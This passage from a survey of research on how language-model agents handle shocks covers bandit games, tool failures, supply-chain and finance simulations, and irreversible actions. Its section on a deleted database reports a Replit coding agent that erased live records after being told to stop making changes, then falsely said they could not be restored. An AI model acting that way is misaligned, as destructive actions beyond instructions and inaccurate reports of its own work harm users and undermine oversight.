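| People | | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

Choosing by coin toss would win 125 times on average in either order. With the fixed order, DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse than chance and GPT-5.2 slightly worse. A player can do worse than chance because the right planet changes soon after the player switches to it, so a player that always switches late spends most of its time on the wrong planet.

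The models left the old planet later than people did, but this did not always lead to more regret. In the random order, Gemini stayed more than three times as long as people but had less regret. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues also count a player as persevering when the same planet is best before and after a spell of equal odds, in which case staying is right. That situation never occurs in the fixed order but accounts for about a quarter of the cases in the random one. It may be why the random order produced both longer persistence and lower regret.

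People are not an ideal standard either, since even the better planet loses one time in five. Suppose the planets pay off 80% and 20% of the time, and a player on the better one thinks there is a 10% chance that they have swapped. A loss is four times as likely if they have, so one loss raises the chance to 31% and a second raises it to 64%. The player should stay after the first loss and switch after the second. The next table compares three simple rules for planets with these payoff rates.

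| Rule | Wins if the planets never swap | Average choices of the wrong planet after a swap, before switching |
|---|---|---|
| Switch after every loss | 68% | 1.3 |
| Switch after two losses in a row | 75% | 2.8 |
| Switch after three losses in a row | 78% | 4.8 |

A player that never switched would win 80% of the time if the planets never swapped. A player that responds faster to real changes therefore does worse when there are none, so the best rule depends on how often changes occur. DeepSeek's rate of 3.5% is still too low for a game with frequent changes.

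The models also seem to be rigid for different reasons. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to their choices. In the fixed order, DeepSeek's estimate of a planet moved 42% of the way towards a win but only 3% of the way towards a loss. Gemini learned about equally from both, at around 25%, but nearly always chose whichever planet looked better, even if the difference was small. Telling a model to give losses more weight might help DeepSeek, but Gemini already weights them about as heavily as wins.

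### When a working tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a similar test with software tools. An agent handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group changed without notice or any change in the tools' descriptions. Each run then branched. In each branch, the agent continued from the same history, but the reliable group stayed the same, switched back to an earlier one, or switched to one that had never worked before.

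| Model | Turns completed with no change | After a return to an earlier group | After a change to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

The branches make this unusually good evidence that the change itself caused the failures. The hardest case was a group that started working after never having worked. The three weaker models left that group out altogether in 34% to 57% of turns, so they could not discover that it now worked.

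GPT-5.5 mostly avoided the problem by calling tools from several groups in the same turn, so it did not have to identify the reliable group as long as one of them worked. This lowered its result on Ye's main score, which rewards calling only the reliable group. But the completion rate did not penalize extra calls, and without a penalty, calling several groups is sensible when a tool may fail without warning. It would be a poor policy if each call cost money, or if the tools sent emails or made bookings.

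### Noticing a change without revising the plan

An agent can notice that something has gone wrong and still not change its plan enough. In an auction game from *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a model competed with three simple programs to sell products to 24 customers. It had to learn from its wins and losses which features each customer valued. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers swapped how much they valued two of the features, and nobody told the model.

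| Model | Change in win rate among these customers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −19.2 |

The table compares the last rounds before the swaps with those 30 to 39 rounds after them, so the models had plenty of time to recover. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had improved the most before the swaps, by 46 and 40 points. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that strong early beliefs are hard to revise. The models' notes give this some support. Opus 4.6 kept a list of offers for each customer under a heading that included the words "DO NOT CHANGE", while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much shorter notes. The models recorded their losses in the notes within a few rounds. Those that failed to recover then settled on one new explanation and kept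 making small adjustments within it.

The comparison doesn't subtract any change among the 12 customers whose tastes stayed the same, so competitors' price changes may account for part of the losses. Adapting well was not enough to win the game, because Opus 4.6 earned more overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro by charging higher margins.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found a similar gap between noticing and revising in agents that type commands into a computer. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and changed something its solution relied on, such as being able to write to a certain folder, so that the original solution failed but another one worked. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on a second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third.

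When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, the agents recovered about 72% of the loss on the first set, so most of the difficulty was in working out what was different, not in carrying out the new solution. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was unusual about equally often (81% and 80% of runs), but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only changed tasks that it could solve at least once.

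The folder had already stopped working when these agents started, and they expected it to work because of training or habit. The study therefore tests whether agents can give up a wrong assumption, but not whether they can judge how long a disturbance will last.

### Why a remedy for one error can worsen the other

Telling a model to react less to news should help when the news is mostly noise, but the same model may already react too little when changes last. The table shows how far Qwen 72B's average squared error would exceed that of the best forecasts if an instruction halved or doubled the weights the model used in the demand experiment.

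| Weights in the stable and changing markets | Extra error, stable market | Extra error, changing market |
|---|---|---|
| As measured (0.40 and 0.52) | 25% | 24% |
| Halved (0.20 and 0.26) | 11% | 105% |
| Doubled (0.81 and 1.03) | 68% | 1% |

Halving the weights removes more than half of the extra error in the stable market and quadruples it in the changing one. Doubling them nearly eliminates the error in the changing market but makes the model much worse at ignoring noise. The difference between Qwen's two weights needs to be larger, and an instruction that moves both in the same direction can't widen it very well.

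Gao and colleagues tried general instructions before they trained their model. Telling it to act as a sophisticated rational investor had almost no effect. A warning against assuming that recent trends will continue moved the slope from −0.260 to −0.150 on the random walk. The warning had the least effect when every shock was temporary and the model most needed to ignore the latest value, moving the slope only from −0.456 to −0.438.

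A more specific instruction can work very well in the right setting. Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models barely improved, and MiMo-V2.5 left out a newly reliable group more often than before. In the planet game, however, if nothing changed, switching after every loss would win only 68% of the time, while staying would win 80%. The rule is useful if a failure usually means that the tool has stopped working, but harmful if good tools often fail by chance.

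Training can teach a model to respond differently to temporary and lasting changes. Qwen's training examples covered all six levels of persistence, so it could not do well by reacting less to everything. After training, its forecasts were much steadier when shocks were temporary, but varied about as much as before on the random walk, where shocks are permanent.

Training on real data is riskier, because the right answer is harder to know. Gao and colleagues also trained the model to forecast monthly share returns, using actual returns from 2001 to 2011, and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024. If one share had returned 10 percentage points more than another in the latest month, the untrained model forecast that it would return 3.9 points more the next month, other things being equal. It actually returned about 0.5 points less. The trained model forecast 1.2 points less, which was much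 closer but overstated the reversal. Training also raised the average forecast from the correct 1.1% a month to 2.9%.

The choice of training tasks matters in the same way for agents. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions, its success rate on changed tasks reached 27.6%, and it did about as well as before on unchanged ones.

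This is a real improvement, but in these tasks an agent gains by dropping an assumption that is no longer true. An agent trained only on such cases might also abandon a good plan when a server is down for a minute. A researcher could test this by giving agents the same error message in two kinds of task, one where the tool works again on the next attempt and one where it never does. If retrying takes little time and effort, the agent should usually try once more before switching when brief failures are common, and switch sooner when they are rare. An agent that retried equally often in both kinds of task would not have learned to tell a temporary failure from a lasting one, even if it scored well in one of them.

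## How language models manage simulated supply chains and firms through shocks

A firm that orders stock can't change its decision as easily as the models in most of the earlier tests could. The goods take days or weeks to arrive, and the firm must pay for them even if it no longer needs them. Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated supply chains and company finances, where a bad response to a shock can keep costing money after the shock ends.

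### Orders that have not arrived yet

Most of the supply-chain tests are versions of the beer game, a management exercise from around 1960 in which a retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Each week, every firm receives the goods its supplier sent earlier, ships what its customer has ordered and decides how much to order itself. It pays a small cost for every unit it holds and a larger one for every unit it owes. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* that the game is hard because the players cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Many players forget to count their supply line, which is what they have ordered but not yet received.

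Suppose customers buy 4 units a week, except for one week when they buy 8. The retailer wants 12 units in stock, and its orders take three weeks to arrive. A careful retailer subtracts what is already on the way before ordering more. A forgetful retailer orders the usual 4 plus the number of units its stock is below 12, and its wholesaler follows the same rule.

| Week | Customers buy | Careful retailer orders | Forgetful retailer orders | Forgetful retailer's stock | Wholesaler orders | Wholesaler's stock |
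|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 44 |

When demand rises for one week, the careful retailer orders 4 extra units once and waits for them. The forgetful one sees the same gap on its shelves three weeks in a row and orders 4 extra units each time. Its wholesaler orders 32 extra units in four weeks and by week 7 holds 44 units, enough for eleven weeks of normal sales.

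Economists call this growth in the swings from one firm to the next the bullwhip effect. They usually measure it by the bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. In 1989 the management scholar John Sterman fitted a rule like the forgetful retailer's to the orders of human players:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

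The forgetful retailer has an α of 1 and a β of 0. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) report in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* that Sterman's players averaged an α of 0.26 and a β of 0.34, meaning the players closed about a quarter of any gap each week and counted about a third of what was on the way.

Advice to ignore sunk costs could make this mistake worse if an agent applied it carelessly. The agent can't get back the money for an order it has placed, but the goods are still coming, so the order still affects its future stock.

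Language models also make the mistake of giving goods on the way less weight than goods in stock. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found this under every condition when they ran the game with two DeepSeek models and two GPT models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. When a stronger model replaced a weaker one at the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that firm's own costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to self-interest, but their game rewards each player for lowering its own cost, so the stronger model may only have been better at pursuing the goal it was given.

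### A typhoon that may not come

Joo and colleagues added a shock that the agents are warned about. In their version, a port lies between an overseas factory and an importer, which supplies a wholesaler and a retailer. The same model runs all four firms as separate agents and places an order for each every day for 40 days. On day 11, a warning gives a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 raises this to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and on day 16 the port authority announces its decision. The importer's orders take four days to arrive, so to get extra goods before any closure, it has to order on day 11 or 12, before the update.

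To judge the size of a response, Joo and colleagues used a standard rule that orders enough to bring stock on hand and on order back up to a fixed target. They raised the importer's target by the expected shortage of 6 units, based on a 50% chance of losing three days' supply at 4 units a day. Across 1,000 simulated sequences of customer demand, this buffer was slightly too large. A 3-unit buffer saved 6.3 on average, or about 1% of the chain's total cost, while the 6-unit buffer saved nothing and a 24-unit buffer cost an extra 111. The importer pays to hold extra stock whether or not the port closes, and the factory can't fill a sudden large order at once.

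| Who places the orders | Extra units ordered on days 11 to 15, if the update is 70% | Change in average cost caused by the warnings | Surplus stock if the update is 30% and the port stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule with the full buffer | 14.0 | −2.0 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 | 54 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 | 104 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 | 139 |

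The first two columns of numbers cover the whole chain. The last is the sum of the surplus units held on each of the 12 days after the port authority's announcement. Each model played only ten demand sequences, so the cost increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but the warnings raised costs for Opus and Sonnet in all ten.

Three of the four models ordered much more than the expected shortage could justify. A bad forecast probably wasn't the cause, because the warnings gave the agents the true probability. The retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port doesn't supply them directly, and that alone can raise costs. When Joo and colleagues gave every firm in the standard chain the full buffer, the warnings raised the chain's average cost by 63, because the firms nearer the customer drained the importer's stock before the port closed.

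The agents placed most of their extra orders under the first warning and couldn't cancel them, so a false alarm left them with surplus stock. Sonnet was also slow to stop ordering extra. On the day an update lowered the risk to 30%, the standard chain ordered 1.9 units less than normal, while the Sonnet chain ordered 5.4 units more than normal.

Opus ordered the most extra stock, but Sonnet lost nearly three times as much as Opus. The size of Sonnet's reaction explains only a small part of its loss, because simple buffers that produced equally large extra orders lost between 23 and 37. Sonnet placed only 27% of its extra orders on the two days when they could still help the importer. From day 16 to day 19, when new orders could no longer get through before the closure, its four firms ordered 31 units more than they did in the same closure without a warning. When placing orders, Sonnet's importer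 accounted for about 27% of the stock already on the way, and its retailer and factory ordered more when more was on the way. The agents on the other three models accounted for between 47% and 90%. Sonnet would therefore probably still have much of its loss if it reacted less to warnings. Joo and colleagues ran all the models at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might help them account for stock on the way.

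### Swings that the shock did not cause

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small models in a similar chain of four firms. Customers wanted about 12 units, give or take 3, in each of 12 rounds. In half the games, a fire in round 5 destroyed the stock of the supplier at the far end of the chain and stopped its production for three rounds. The table gives average bullwhip ratios.

| Who places the orders | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire |
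|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that passes each order on unchanged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Standard rule with a target stock | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 |

At the retailer, the variance of the models' orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for the standard rule. The fire caused little of this amplification, since the retailers' ratios were nearly as high without it. The standard rule is also not a very demanding comparison because, unlike the rule that simply passes orders on, it re-estimates demand every round and so reacts to random changes.

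Amar traces much of the models' variation to ordering in batches. In a typical game, Luna's retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. Saving up orders makes sense if each one carries a fixed fee, as with the warehouse that paid an agency for each change in staff, but this game had no such fee. Luna's orders could come from a habit of running stock down and refilling it in large lots, even though they look like a series of panics and recoveries.

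A second set of games with the same demand produced very different results. In one game with a fire, the bullwhip ratio of Luna's factory was 6.9 in the first set and 113.4 in the second. The fire appeared to multiply the ratio for this firm by about six in the second set but to make almost no difference in the first. With only three games for each condition, Amar could not establish how any one model responds to a fire. In both sets, DeepSeek's orders varied more than the standard rule's at every firm. Amar also found that the software had recorded failed calls to a model as orders of zero, so some technical faults had looked like erratic management.

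Long and colleagues studied this instability by running the same 25-week beer game 30 times with each model. They used the classic demand pattern, in which customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and then 8 a week for the rest of the game. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. Even without the shock, when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, the agents' orders differed from run to run, and the differences grew over time and with distance from the customer. A small difference in one early order changes the stock that every later decision depends on.

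A model can do well at single orders and still show a large bullwhip effect in a supply chain. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on a beer game and on a simpler problem with one order for each selling period and no leftover stock carried forward. In the simpler problem, only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no tendency to order too close to average demand. All five models showed a bullwhip effect in the beer game, and Gemini's was the largest.

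### What steadied the orders

Showing each firm more of the chain usually helped. In the worked example, a wholesaler that could see the retailer's sales would have known by week 2 that the rise had ended. Jiang and colleagues showed every firm the others' stock and backlogs, which lowered the average variance of orders by 31% to 56%, depending on the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, shared information lowered the bullwhip effect of Qwen-2.5-72B by more than half. It lowered GPT-4o's almost to zero, but only because the model started copying its partners, so steady orders aren't always evidence of good decisions.

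Long and colleagues found that telling every firm the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38% across four models. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility helped a weak model further, but made the more advanced ones do worse than they had with the current figure alone.

They also tried two remedies that act on the orders themselves, both with the small model Qwen-3 4B. The first capped spending at twice total customer demand. The second trained a single model on the experience of all four firms in simulated games, then gave each firm its own copy. The variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the average.

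| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With a spending limit | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| With shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The limit stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing an enormous order. In another comparison in the paper, it lowered Qwen's average cost by only 3%, so its effect on average cost is uncertain. The limit is also easier to choose in a simulation, where the experimenter knows total demand in advance. A real firm that set it too low could not respond properly to a permanent rise in demand.

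Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs did worse than no training. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents need feedback from the whole system. But training for their best shared model also scored each decision by one firm's own later costs, so that model may have done better because it had learned what all four positions were like. They tested the trained model on the lasting rise in demand from 4 to 8, which doesn't show whether it would respond less to a temporary rise.

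Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the orders more reliable. This method removes random errors, but if the model's answers usually fail to account for the supply line, the most common answer will too.

### Running out of cash in a downturn

An agent can also fail because it did too little before the shock. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models manage a consumer lender's finances for 132 simulated months in an environment called EnterpriseArena. The company starts with $15 million, and the run ends if its cash falls below zero. Each month the agent can close the books to see the company's true position, ask for new capital, or do nothing. Investors and lenders may refuse, and approved money takes one to six months to arrive. Market conditions are favourable at first and later turn bad.

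| Who manages the cash | Runs that survived | Average capital raised | Average peak cash | Months with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% | $207 million | $181 million | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $92 million | $100 million | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $62 million | $54 million | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $2 million | $39 million | 99% |

Only 16% of the models' runs survived, and most of the failures came between months 40 and 60, as conditions worsened. The professionals had built up most of their cash in the first 20 months. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smallest models, was the only one with a comparable reserve. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never closed the books. It put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

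A cash reserve is valuable because money is hardest to raise when a firm needs it most. Suppose a request for capital succeeds half the time in good conditions and one time in ten during a downturn, and the firm has time for five requests. The chance that all five fail is 3% in good conditions and 59% in the downturn. A firm that waits until it sees the downturn has lost most of its chance to respond. Waiting too long is the opposite of the over-reaction in the typhoon test, and telling an agent to stay calm would probably make the delay worse.

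It is less clear that the agents failed because they didn't foresee the downturn. In this simulation, money from new shareholders carries no interest and any cash left at the end counts towards the final score, so an agent has a reason to raise money this way even if it expects good conditions to last. The professionals may have done so partly for that reason. GPT-5.4 had a more basic problem. It analysed the company's position in the first month, never revisited that analysis, and ran out of cash after 43 months on average.

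Newer models also have trouble in *CEO-Bench* (2026), where an agent runs a startup for 500 days. Most struggled to avoid bankruptcy. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best runs with more than the initial $1 million, but every model did worse than a program following fixed rules.

### Noticing a problem and paying for it

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, try to distinguish agents that misunderstand a shock from agents that understand it but respond badly, a difference that total cost alone doesn't show. Their agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Before each order, it has to write down what it thinks is happening. Six hidden conditions, including port congestion and the health of a supplier, change at random between normal and bad. The agent sees only imperfect signs of them, such as waiting times at the port, and can't influence the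 conditions themselves.

For comparison, Deb and Krishnan wrote a program that receives the same signs as the agents. It updates the probability of each condition by Bayes' rule, samples about 200 possible futures, and chooses the order or other action with the lowest average cost. An agent scores 1 if its costs match the program's and 0 if they match those of a fixed ordering rule that ignores the signs.

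Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all noticed between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of the four did worse than the rule that ignores everything. The two low scorers noticed problems slightly sooner than the other two, and ran out of stock less often than them in weeks when they had diagnosed a problem correctly, so they probably spent too much on protection. Air freight, for example, costs $15 a unit and sea freight $4, while failing to supply a unit costs $20.

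As in the auction game, noticing a problem was not enough for a model to respond well. But a model can identify a problem and still misjudge how long it will last. The program has the exact probability that each problem will continue, while the models get only a verbal description. A model could correctly report that the port was congested, greatly overestimate how long the congestion would last, and spend too much on air freight. Deb and Krishnan would count this as a failure to act well on a correct belief, although the cause would be a bad forecast.

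*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests premature commitment more directly. An agent faces 60 problems of eight kinds and may build only three reusable tools, each of which solves one kind. Three of the kinds make up about 85% of the problems, but the agent doesn't know which. Waiting until a kind has appeared twice means missing one problem, while building a tool for a rare kind uses up one of the three tools.

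| Model | Commitments made at first sight, choosing coloured balls | Commitments made at first sight, writing scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 100% |

The models usually waited when the problems were coloured balls that they could keep or pass over. When they had to write working scripts, they almost always committed at once, although the sequence of kinds was the same. Having to write code caused most of this change in every model except Sol, even when the reward didn't depend on whether the code worked. So a model that waits correctly in a written puzzle may still commit too early in a real task.

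### A test that would separate the errors

These simulations don't separate several possible errors. A large order during a shock may come from a bad forecast, an excessive response to a good forecast, a forgotten supply line or a habit of ordering in batches. None of the designs compares an agent that has already spent money with an otherwise identical one that has not. The surcharge problem could supply that comparison. The design that follows is an illustration, and no one has reported running it as an experiment. *STOCKTAKE* seems to be the closest published test, but it deliberately varies how the hidden problems overlap.

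The surcharge is again 10 a week, and the equipment costs twelve weekly instalments of 5. The agent sees a record of past surcharges, half of them brief and half persistent, with the same chances of ending as before. The experimenter varies three things, which gives eight versions. The surcharge either ends after two weeks or lasts for twenty. The firm either can return the equipment at any time and owe nothing more, or owes all twelve instalments once it signs. The firm has either paid a deposit of 30 to reserve the equipment or won the same reservation in a lottery. The deposit can't be recovered and doesn't reduce the price. The deposit and lottery descriptions are equally long, and the firm has the same amount of cash left in both.

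The first row of the table below repeats the best plan under each contract. The deposit should make no difference. The length of the shock should make no difference in the first two weeks either, because the agent can't yet know it. Each week, the experimenter would also ask a separate copy of the agent how likely the surcharge is to persist, so that the question doesn't affect the original agent's choice.

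| Error | Forecast | Binding contract | Cancellable contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About right | Signs in week 3 if the surcharge continues | Starts at once and returns the equipment when the surcharge ends |
| Over-reaction in the forecast | Persistence too likely | Signs in week 1 or 2 | As with no error |
| Premature commitment | About right | Signs in week 1 or 2 | As with no error |
| Under-reaction to a lasting shock | Persistence too unlikely after several weeks | Signs late or never | As with no error |
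| Sunk-cost bias | About right | Signs earlier if it paid the deposit | Keeps paying after the surcharge ends, and for longer if it paid the deposit |
| Perseveration | About right | May keep paying the surcharge after week 3 | Keeps paying after the surcharge ends, with or without the deposit |

The experimenter would measure the regret of each choice and the money the firm pays after the surcharge has ended. Under the binding contract, signing has a regret of 8.2 in week 1 and 2.3 in week 2. If the surcharge stops after the second week, the firm still owes 50 or 55, but the agent makes no new mistake by paying it. Under the cancellable contract, each instalment paid after the surcharge has ended is a new mistake with a regret of 5.

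An agent that over-reacts and one that commits prematurely both sign too early, and they differ only in their forecasts. To tell them apart, the experimenter could give half of the agents the correct probabilities every week. If those agents still signed in the first week, bad forecasts would not fully explain the error. The cancellable contract also helps detect excessive caution, because an agent that treats it as binding and waits a week has a regret of 6.4.

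An agent that won the reservation without paying a deposit may still keep paying because of a sunk-cost bias, since the instalments it has already paid are sunk too. The evidence for the bias is therefore the difference in how long agents that paid the deposit and agents that won the reservation keep paying. If there is no difference, perseveration is the more likely explanation.

The same case could also test whether an agent fails to prepare. Once a surcharge has begun, the right to cancel is worth about 24 to the firm, since it lowers the average cost of the best plan from 51.8 to 28. If the supplier is charging its normal price and there is a one-in-four chance that it will add a surcharge this year, the firm should be willing to pay up to about 6 in advance for the right to cancel. An agent that refused to buy it for 3 would make the same kind of mistake as a finance manager who builds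 no reserve.

The agent should do all of this as a purchasing job, with tools that place orders and sign contracts, because *AllocBench* suggests that the errors might not appear in answers to a written question. The experiment would also need many more runs than the supply-chain pilots used. If 30% of agents signed early without the deposit and 40% did so with it, the experimenter would need about 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

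## Whether agents recognise irreversible actions, and how to keep actions undoable

In the surcharge experiment, the agent is told which contract it can cancel. An agent working with ordinary software usually has to find out for itself whether it can undo an action, and it can mistake a permanent action for a reversible one or a reversible action for a permanent one. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database, then wrongly told the owner that nobody could restore the data.

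### A deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted to the agent. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had not realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data, so the agent could delete live records while it worked on the code. He had also told it to stop making changes, and says he warned it eleven times in capital letters.

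The cause is less certain. SaaStr says the agent "panicked" and ran destructive commands when its database queries came back empty. But *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent itself gave this explanation when Lemkin questioned it. A language model can give a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it, so the explanation is weak evidence without a log of what the agent did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the statements Nolan quotes do not give a cause. If the agent's explanation is right, the agent over-reacted, because an empty result can come from a badly written query or a brief fault, and running the query again would have taken almost no effort.

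The data was recovered. In a post from 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked even though the agent had said it was impossible. Nolan reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

The agent's mistake about recovery was avoidable. According to Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reversed changes to the database. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. What a rollback restores can also change over time. By June 2026, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback left the database alone unless the user chose to include it, and restoring live data took a separate procedure.

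The deletion was therefore reversible, but Lemkin could easily have treated it as permanent and started rebuilding the records by hand. He told Nolan that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent.

### When reading removes an option

We can't tell from one incident how often agents overlook an action's consequences. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested five models in 60 small invented worlds where reading has hidden consequences. Normally an agent can't lose by reading something, for the same reason that option value is never negative, but Zhang added a rule under which it can.

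In one world, a troupe is due to perform a dragon dance at a Sunday parade. The dance happens only if the dragon head was loaded onto the troupe's van on Saturday and the troupe goes to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that someone loaded the head, and the right gate is equally likely to be east or west. The agent can travel back to Saturday once, load the head, and tell the troupe which gate to use. Before travelling, it can read the parade notice, which names the gate, and look at a photo of the hall taken an hour after the van left. A map of the parade route is also available, but it doesn't help.

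Whatever the agent has read must stay true after it travels back, so if the photo shows the head still on its stand, the agent can no longer load the head.

| What the agent reads before travelling | Chance of success without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the notice | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing, so it guesses the gate | 50% | 50% |
| The notice and the photo | 100% | 30% |
| Only the photo | 50% | 15% |

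Looking at the photo first therefore has a regret of 70 percentage points. The agent would learn whether it needs to load the head, but it doesn't need to know, because it can carry the head to the van either way.

Zhang's solver works through every possible sequence of actions by backward induction, so it gives the exact regret of each step. In 30 of the worlds, one record is a trap like the photo. In another 15, the agent has to read a certain record to do well, and in the last 15, the most useful record locks a fact but is still worth reading. An agent that never read anything would succeed 66% of the time in the trap worlds, where the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, and 50% of the time in the worlds with a necessary record, where the best policy succeeds 96% of the time.

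Each model played each world 12 times under each version of the rule. The table covers the 30 trap worlds.

| Model | Read the trap, no lock | Read the trap, lock | One reminder in the rule | A reminder on every record | Success with the lock | Success with a reminder on every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 14% | 3% | 82% | 89% |
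| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 27% | 6% | 76% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 27% | 1% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 71% | 70% | 45% | 47% |

The best possible success rate with the lock was 91% in these games. The first column is a control in which the agent is told that reading never limits what it can change, so reading the trap does no harm. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly in the control, so they understood the stories and could plan. Sonnet read the trap more often when it was harmful than when harmless.

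These three models also understood the lock. After a trap had blocked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change. Sonnet attempted it about two times in five, but only when nothing else could work, and it usually wrote that the attempt would fail. But all three failed to apply the rule before reading. In one world, Haiku worked out that acting at once would succeed 60% of the time and that an unfavourable photo would make the task impossible. It had the numbers to calculate that looking first would lower its chances to 30%, but it looked at the photo without comparing the two options.

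The most effective reminder was a single sentence under every record, stating that reading it could make some changes impossible. Because the sentence also appeared under harmless records, it gave no clue about which one to avoid. Notes that named the fact each record would lock worked no better. Zhang did not separate the effect of repeating the sentence from the effect of placing it next to each choice.

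With the reminder, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet still read the necessary record at least 95% of the time in the 16 trap worlds that also held one, so it didn't make them avoid reading altogether. But Zhang didn't test the reminder on records that lock a fact and are still worth reading, where excessive caution would be most likely to appear.

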